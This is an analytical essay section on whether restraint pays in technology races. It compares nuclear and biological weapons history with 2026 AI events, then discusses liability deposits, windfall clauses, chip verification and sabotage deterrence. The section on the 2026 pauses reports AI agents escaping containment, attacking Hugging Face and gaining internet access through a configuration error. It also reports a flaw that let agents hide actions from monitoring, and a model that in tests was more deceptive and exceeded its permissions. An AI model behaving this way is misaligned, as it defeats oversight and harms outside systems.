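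The answer to the first question was probably yes. Soviet physicists, including Andrei Sakharov, had worked on the idea since at least 1948. The United States carried out its first full-scale test in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and one comparable to the American design in November 1955. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have carried on in either case. This is unusually direct evidence that a rival would have built a weapon anyway, though Sakharov was a young physicist at the time and had no part in Stalin's decisions.

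Even so, Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited instead of starting work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950. It already had many atomic bombs and could make much bigger ones, and he thought it could have caught up soon after a Soviet test. Going first may also have helped the Soviet Union. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews suggested in 1990 that Soviet scientists learned how the American design worked by analysing fallout from the 1952 test, but veterans of the Soviet programme denied this.

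Nobody tried Fermi and Rabi's proposal. Sakharov's judgement is about what would have happened if the United States had simply stopped, so it is weaker evidence of how Stalin would have responded to an offer that both countries stop. If he had accepted and then cheated, the United States could have followed with its own test within a few years.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. The United States destroyed its stocks and kept only defensive research. Nixon's officials had little firm intelligence about the Soviet programme, but they didn't think they needed to match it, because the United States could answer any biological attack with nuclear weapons. They also worried about weaker countries acquiring biological weapons. The Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*,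 a 2017 study of what AI policy can learn from earlier military technologies, attributes the change in policy to the falling cost and complexity of these weapons. A country that already has nuclear weapons gains little from a cheap alternative and has much to lose if everyone else gets one. If the United States had kept improving its biological weapons, it would have shown poorer countries what to copy.

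The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but didn't provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed, then greatly expanded its programme in secret. From 1973 much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992.

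Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who left for the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon. They assumed that the American programme had continued in secret and that they were catching up with it, which complicates what looks like the clearest example of a rival taking advantage of restraint. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has suggested that the United States encouraged the Soviet suspicion by using double agents to pass on false information about secret American weapons work. If he is right, part of the American government was undermining the country's own example of restraint.

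Alibek's account may be partly an excuse, and the Soviet programme had other causes. Soviet biologists wanted money for genetic engineering, and offering to develop weapons was a good way to get it. The programme might have grown just as much if the United States had continued its own, or even more, since the Soviets could have copied real American advances.

The United States seems to have lost very little. It faced a larger Soviet arsenal than it knew about, but its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, and neither superpower is known to have used biological weapons against the other. American restraint did not protect the people of Sverdlovsk from the Soviet programme, but it prevented the accidents that an American programme might have had and helped establish a norm that most countries have kept.

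### Google and Project Maven

When a company turns down military work, its closest rivals are usually other companies in the same country. The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage with machine learning. Google's involvement became public in March 2018. Thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

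Other large companies said they wouldn't follow. In October 2018 Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also promised to keep supplying the armed forces.

Palantir, a data analysis company that works closely with the armed forces, became the main contractor. The Defense Department announced a $480 million contract for Palantir's Maven Smart System on 29 May 2024, and a year later raised the ceiling by $795 million, to almost $1.3 billion. Palantir clearly didn't share Google's objection to the work, but the announcements don't include terms of use, so they don't show whether it accepted any limits.

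Google removed the pledge about weapons from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained the new principles by citing a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. The rival that mattered when Google refused the work had been another American contractor, but by the time it dropped the refusal it was thinking about China.

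The replacement fraction for Google's refusal looks close to 1, because the armed forces got the system and there is little sign of a long delay. But Google's employees had asked that their company not be in the business of war, and they got that. Bernard Williams might have thought that was reason enough to refuse.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was willing to work for the military but refused to let its Claude models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and wouldn't let a supplier restrict how it did so, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to control weapons on their own and that domestic surveillance would violate people's rights, as Outlook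 Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports.

After the negotiations failed, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for foreign adversaries. Military contractors would have to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, but the company warned that the label could cost it billions in lost business and damage to its reputation.

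Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It published some of the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), using the administration's name for the Defense Department. The Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

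OpenAI described its limits as close to Anthropic's, but the one on weapons depends on rules that the government can change. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control over a type of weapon and no law required it, the quoted clause would no longer prevent the models from being used in that weapon without human control. OpenAI argues that running the models in its own cloud and keeping its own staff involved also provide practical protection. On paper, OpenAI accepted somewhat weaker limits than Anthropic, the company it replaced. Anthropic's refusal may still have made the final terms stricter, because it drew public attention to the surveillance clause just as OpenAI was signing.

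It isn't publicly known whether the Pentagon has since used any company's AI in the ways that Anthropic refused to allow. The Pentagon also hasn't found a perfect substitute for Anthropic's AI. Seventeen former national security officials pointed out in a court filing on 20 October that the Pentagon is still interested in Claude Mythos for its cyber capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

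The courts have disagreed about the government's response. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found the designation "illegal and baseless", and ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it publicly. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. It didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from defence work, but not from other government work.

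Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court hadn't decided two days later, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that it would probably agree.

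A supplier that turns down a contract normally loses only that contract to a competitor. If the government can also punish the supplier through a designation like this one, L becomes much larger, and the other companies know it. The former officials warned that AI developers would be less willing to set limits if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to the same treatment.

### The pauses of 2026

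OpenAI stopped parts of its work twice in 2026, both times after its agents escaped the environments meant to contain them. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, it halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI describes these measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and says they brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

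A second concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI decided that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy. Many Astra experiments had to wait for stronger security. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had publicly slowed a model because of cyber concerns. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run.

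Then, on 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic also had incidents. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Both companies had their own reasons to stop, so the timing doesn't show that either was following the other.

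Competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, calling them "the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work". It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon at about the time that pause ended. No competitor seems to have stopped training because OpenAI had.

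OpenAI didn't expect them to. Jakob Pachocki, its chief scientist, spoke in August of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company paused anyway, and the earlier accounting helps explain why. If an OpenAI agent breaks into another company's systems, OpenAI faces the lawsuits and investigations. If OpenAI prevents the break-in, no rival commits it instead. The replacement fraction for this kind of accident is close to 0, so even a selfish company has reason to stop and fix the problem. It would have much less reason to stop if the danger were superintelligence, which a rival might build a few months later.

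The pauses were also short compared with the lead over China, which is six or seven months. Together the two halts in training lasted about 25 days, roughly an eighth of that lead, and neither stopped all of OpenAI's research. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs. Even if that applied to all of OpenAI's model development, it would delay progress by less than a month on IFP's figures, in which each halving of computing power causes a delay of 3.25 months.

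During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Redwood Research and METR, another AI safety organisation, found further weaknesses in a separate review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. The first pause evidently hadn't been long enough to find everything, since another model got out three weeks after the largest run restarted.

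On 28 September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks and that OpenAI kept refining the underlying model for later versions. Business customers don't want an agent that misreports what it has done, so both safety and commercial interest favored holding the model back.

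TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Alibaba, Google and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November. OpenAI released its model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. Astra beat Anthropic's newest model by 5.5% on one test of AI agents, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It was also the first model OpenAI had released with a "High" rating for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. So holding back one model didn't noticeably hurt OpenAI's position or do much to slow the growth of the capability that worries Amodei most.

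### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the decision-makers believed about the rival | What the rival was doing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944 | Germany might be ahead | Germany had given up in 1942 | Almost everyone carried on, and the United States used the bomb on Japan |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | The Soviet Union could build it | Soviet physicists were already working on it | Both countries built it, about three years apart |
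| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | The United States didn't need to match the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union expanded in secret, apparently believing the United States was cheating | A leak killed at least 66 people, but neither used the weapons on the other |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google acted on its employees' objections more than on any view of its rivals | Other companies wanted the work | The project grew under Palantir |
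| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Anthropic held to its limits although the Pentagon could go elsewhere | OpenAI signed within hours | The Pentagon got other models, and how it uses them isn't public |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | Rivals would soon face the same dangers | They kept releasing models | OpenAI fixed some flaws and resumed within weeks |

These few cases are a poor sample of what happens when a state or company holds back. They are famous largely because a weapon got built or an argument became public. When a government quietly decides against a weapon and its rivals never build it either, historians have little to write about. These cases therefore probably make restraint look less successful than it is.

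The technologies also differed greatly in how useful they were to their owners. The United States gave up biological weapons, which added little to its nuclear arsenal, but not the hydrogen bomb, which seemed to add a great deal. Fear of aerial bombing led to a treaty against it in 1899, but aircraft were too useful to give up. The Belfer Center's study notes that governments soon abandoned their restraint, and the treaty didn't prevent air war in the First World War. The study concludes that armies will find AI as irresistible as aircraft. If usefulness explains these decisions, the rival's behaviour may have mattered less than the decision-makers claimed. Truman might have wanted a hydrogen bomb even if the Russians couldn't build one, and the scientists at Los Alamos kept working after their rival had disappeared.

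Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is a poor guide to whether anyone will give up advanced AI, which would be extremely useful even to a company or country with no rival. It better illustrates what happens when a rival can't check whether the other side has stopped. The United States had stopped, but by Alibek's account the people running the Soviet programme went on competing with it for years.

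## Ways to make restraint pay

In the earlier accounting, a party builds when b + L, its total gain from building, exceeds s(1 − r)H, the part of the harm it would avoid by holding back. To change a selfish party's mind, somebody has to make building more burdensome or less likely to succeed, make coming second less damaging, or give the party good reason to think its rival will hold back too.

Tan calculates how big some of these changes would have to be. The earlier example assumed a prize of 100, an investment of 10, a loss of 200 for each country in a catastrophe and a 0.6 chance of safety. With those figures, a country expected −30 from deploying first and −80 from coming second. Unless something closes that gap of 50, each country will try to go first.

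### Making the builder pay

Tan suggests that a regulator should make developers pay a large deposit before they deploy AGI. An independent custodian would hold the money and return it after a safe deployment. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose its deposit, even if nothing went wrong. Collecting the money in advance avoids the problem that a bankrupt company can't pay for a disaster, and that after the worst disasters there might be nobody left to sue it.

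The deposit works because only the country that goes first can lose it, so it doesn't cancel out as the catastrophe does. Tan calculates that the deposit should be twice one country's loss from a catastrophe, or 400 in the example, so that the leader takes both countries' losses into account. He concedes that no company or government could post that much if the catastrophe were global ruin, but thinks the rule is more practical for severe but survivable disasters, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

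A smaller deposit could stop a particular race. Tan's formula assumes that the leader loses the deposit only if the deployment goes wrong, which happens 40% of the time in the example. A deposit of 125 then costs the leader 50 on average, which closes the gap between the expected prize and the investment. Under the rule he describes in words, a developer without a certificate loses the deposit for certain, so 50 would be enough. Both deposits would stay the same even if the catastrophe were ten times worse, because they depend on what the winner expects to gain. Demanding a deposit in proportion to that gain is less absurd than demanding twice the cost of global ruin, but the sum is still huge. A company that expected to win a tenth of the $30 trillion market that Anthropic describes to investors would have to deposit about $3 trillion.

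The more serious difficulty is that no regulator has power over both American and Chinese developers. If the United States required deposits from its developers, they would prefer to come second, but their Chinese rivals would still have the same reason to go first. Liability therefore works better in a race between companies in one country, where a single law can cover all of them.

### Making second place worth having

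Tan's other remedy is to give the loser part of the prize. Under his formula, the follower in the example must receive about 47% of the value of a safe AGI. The share has to be this large because the leader's only extra cost is the investment of 10. If they split the prize equally, the leader would have spent 10 for nothing, and nobody would want to go first, however large the prize. Stopping a race for a prize of 100 requires a share of about 42%. If the leader also risks a deposit of 50, the necessary share falls to 25% by Tan's formula.

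Even a quarter is a lot to promise an enemy. President Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A country could share money or new medicines fairly easily, but governments worry most about military superiority, which two rivals can't both have.

Companies compete mainly for money, which is easier to divide. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI developers to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. A losing company receives nothing directly, unlike Tan's follower, but it loses less by comparison because the winner keeps less and the rest goes to causes the loser may also value.

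Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a promise to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which developers give up safety for speed. When developers know one another's abilities, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is its lead in ability divided by its "enmity", up to a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how bad a rival's victory would be for a developer, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, its enmity is in effect multiplied by

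(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

where d measures on the same scale how bad it is for the money to go to charity instead of to the developer.

Suppose one of two companies has a lead of 0.2, both have an enmity of 0.8, and both promise to give away 80% of the prize. Winning safely and keeping the whole prize is worth 1.

| | No clause | Clause, d = 0.2 | Clause, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 25% | 100% | 45% |
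| Leading company's expected result | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Other company's expected result | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

In the middle column, the leading company gives away four-fifths of its winnings and still ends up with more than three times as much as it would without the clause, because it no longer expects to destroy the prize by hurrying. But this assumes the company values a donated dollar almost as much as one it keeps. If it cares as little about charity as about its rival (d = 0.8), it does worse with the clause than without it, so it has no reason to sign.

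Bova and colleagues find that joining benefits companies in a wide range of cases, especially when the race is most dangerous. To get everyone to sign, they suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that no company risks being the only one to give its profits away. Making sure the winner pays is harder, because a company with that much money and such powerful AI might be able to obstruct the courts. Bova and colleagues reply that companies have a strong incentive to find a credible way of committing themselves, but that incentive doesn't guarantee they will find one.

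A country can also reduce the harm of coming second, without its rival's agreement, by preparing to withstand whatever the winner might do. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict over AI by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, an approach inspired by the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If the United States could expect to ride out a Chinese breakthrough, L would be smaller and American leaders would have less reason to rush. Resilience would do less to protect anyone from a superintelligence that had escaped its makers. It would also be a poor answer to someone like Bessent, who thinks nothing else would matter if China pulled away.

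### Checking on the rival

The Soviet biologists who assumed that America was still making biological weapons had no inspectors to tell them otherwise. Verification is meant to correct this kind of mistake by lowering a country's estimate of the probability that its rival will go ahead. In Tan's example, where waiting is better if that probability is below 37.5%, inspections that lowered a country's estimate from 50% to 20% would give it a reason to wait, and neither country would have to give up any of the prize.

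Advanced chips are the easiest thing to check because few companies can make them and developers need enormous numbers of them. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes requiring sellers to get a licence for each sale and owners to report every resale or move. A chip can also estimate its own location by timing signals from several known points. The estimate is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, but that is usually enough to show which country the chip is in.

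Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. Inspectors could visit them, and cameras that reveal any tampering could then confirm that the declared chips were still there.

It is much harder to see what the chips are doing, since the same data centre can answer customers' questions or train a new model. A chip's built-in software could prevent it from joining a large unapproved cluster, or from switching to training without permission. Inspectors could learn more by reading the developer's code, but no company wants a rival country's inspectors reading its code. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that an AI system could examine the code on site and report only whether the project was keeping to the agreed limits, though it calls the idea speculative.

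Many of these measures are designed to stop smugglers and terrorists. A government with skilled engineers and its own data centres would be much harder to control, particularly if it used domestically made chips. Inspectors would also struggle to detect a research idea that let a developer do more with the same chips.

Tan expects verification to help most while both countries are far from success. A leader that can see its rival is years behind can take its time, as if it had no rival. But verification also lets the country in second place see when it is about to lose. Suppose it learns that the leader will soon deploy a system with a 60% chance of being safe. In the example, it expects −80 if it lets this happen, so it would do better to deploy its own system first if that system had more than about a 43% chance of being safe. The inspections would then have raised the risk of catastrophe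 from 40% to as much as 57%. Tan recommends combining verification with a share of the prize. If the country in second place were going to receive a quarter, it would rush only if its own system had at least a 53% chance of being safe.

Bitter enemies have agreed to such restrictions before. Allison points out in *The National Insecurity of AI* that the United States and the Soviet Union found common interests even though each saw the other as a mortal threat. Both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and each wanted the other to keep firm control of its own. When the Americans invented electronic locks that stopped anyone from using a weapon without the president's authorisation, it was in their interest for the Soviets to have similar locks. The United States and China have the same kind of interest in each other's ability to control AI. But governments owned the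 nuclear weapons they negotiated over, whereas private companies build most advanced AI, so each government would also have to make its companies comply.

### Threatening the rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that states would keep a promise to stop. Armed forces want some of the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The three propose relying instead on a threat they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

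A rival would start by spying on the developer. It might then secretly interfere with training or make chips fail more often, and later launch open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them. If those failed, it could bomb the data centres or threaten something unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already vulnerable to each other in this way, because data centres are too large to hide and very expensive to bury. To keep the situation stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals don't attack data centres that only run ordinary services.

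MAIM makes racing less attractive by lowering the chance that a racer wins the prize. If the prize is worth 100 and the attempt costs 10, then, leaving catastrophe aside, racing is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 10%, so sabotage has to work at least 90% of the time to deter it. If the prize is worth 1,000, as it might be to a government that expects to dominate the world, sabotage has to work at least 99% of the time.

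Critics doubt that sabotage would be nearly that reliable. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a developer whose training run is sabotaged can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay's author had seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them.

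Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND add that a state that gives up its project in response to a threat loses about as much as one whose project the enemy destroys, so it may as well carry on and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat would be useful even if the state carried on, because the state would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research, and might choose methods that alarmed its rivals less. This seems right, but it is an argument that the threat of sabotage would slow a race, not that it would prevent one.

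Critics also dispute when to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would set the threshold at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. MIRI objects that AI takes over research gradually, so a state could approach the threshold in steps too small to justify an attack. Once it crossed the threshold, other states might have little time to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections estimate months or years.

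Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a government that shuts down another country's power grid knows it has done so, whereas it might not know when its companies' AI systems had begun to do most of the research, and its rivals would know even less. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress reliably is harder than MAIM's creators acknowledge.

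Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to use the threat of sabotage to get them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to attack dangerous projects until it can tell which ones are dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government that had promised to attack would feel more pressure to act on poor information.

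MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe. Countries would then have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, or at least wait for them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

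An escaped AI agent could also look like sabotage. If a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese data centre, Beijing might not believe it was an accident, especially if Washington had announced it was prepared to attack data centres.

### What the racers had agreed by December 2026

The first attempt at restraint in 2026 was a February summit in Spain on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which 85 countries attended. According to Reuters, 35 of them endorsed principles that included human responsibility for AI weapons and careful testing. The United States and China did not, although the principles had no legal force and the United States had endorsed a similar document in Seoul in 2024. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben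 Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

September's appeals and promises came from companies. Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development won praise from competitors, but neither they nor Anthropic committed to slowing down. The clearest result was that Anthropic, and then OpenAI, promised to admit permanent outside evaluators, which is a form of verification.

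On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It improves on the evaluator pledges by including more of the main American rivals. If they all keep to it, a company that spends time on safety checks has less reason to fear that the others are skipping them. The accord doesn't apply to any Chinese company.

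The US-China talks are the only one of these efforts that includes both leading rivals. Their negotiators discussed AI shortly before Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in late September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. The two presidents then agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November, and to set up a separate channel for reporting serious incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents the two countries would report or how much they would tell each other.

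Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that by 11 November Bessent was saying the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said they were still establishing the incident channel.

| Agreement | Who takes part | Does it bind their rivals? | What it could change |
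|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM principles | 35 countries, but not the United States or China | No, and not legally binding on those who endorsed them | The harm done by these countries' own weapons |
| Call to pace the frontier | Amodei, with verbal support from competitors | No, and it doesn't oblige supporters to slow down | Companies' belief that others would slow down too |
| Evaluator pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each depends on the company's own promise | What outsiders know about each company's care |
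| White House accord | Six American companies | It includes several American rivals but no Chinese ones, and isn't enforceable | The care taken by American companies |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Both governments | It includes both, but sets no limit on AI development | The risk of misreading an accident, and perhaps the quality of testing |

None of these agreements makes a developer pay for the danger it creates or gives the loser of the race a share of the winner's gains. But the US-China talks are part of a wider package in which officials recommended lowering tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Each country could withhold those cuts if the other broke its word, though neither has said it would.

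Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations between the United States and China allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still expects talks to help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

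The incident channel also needs domestic rules before it can work. Paul Triolo, the consultant, told VOA that each government would first have to make its big AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. With a higher threshold, each government would have to reveal fewer embarrassing failures to its rival, but it would also get less warning of a danger its own companies might be about to create.
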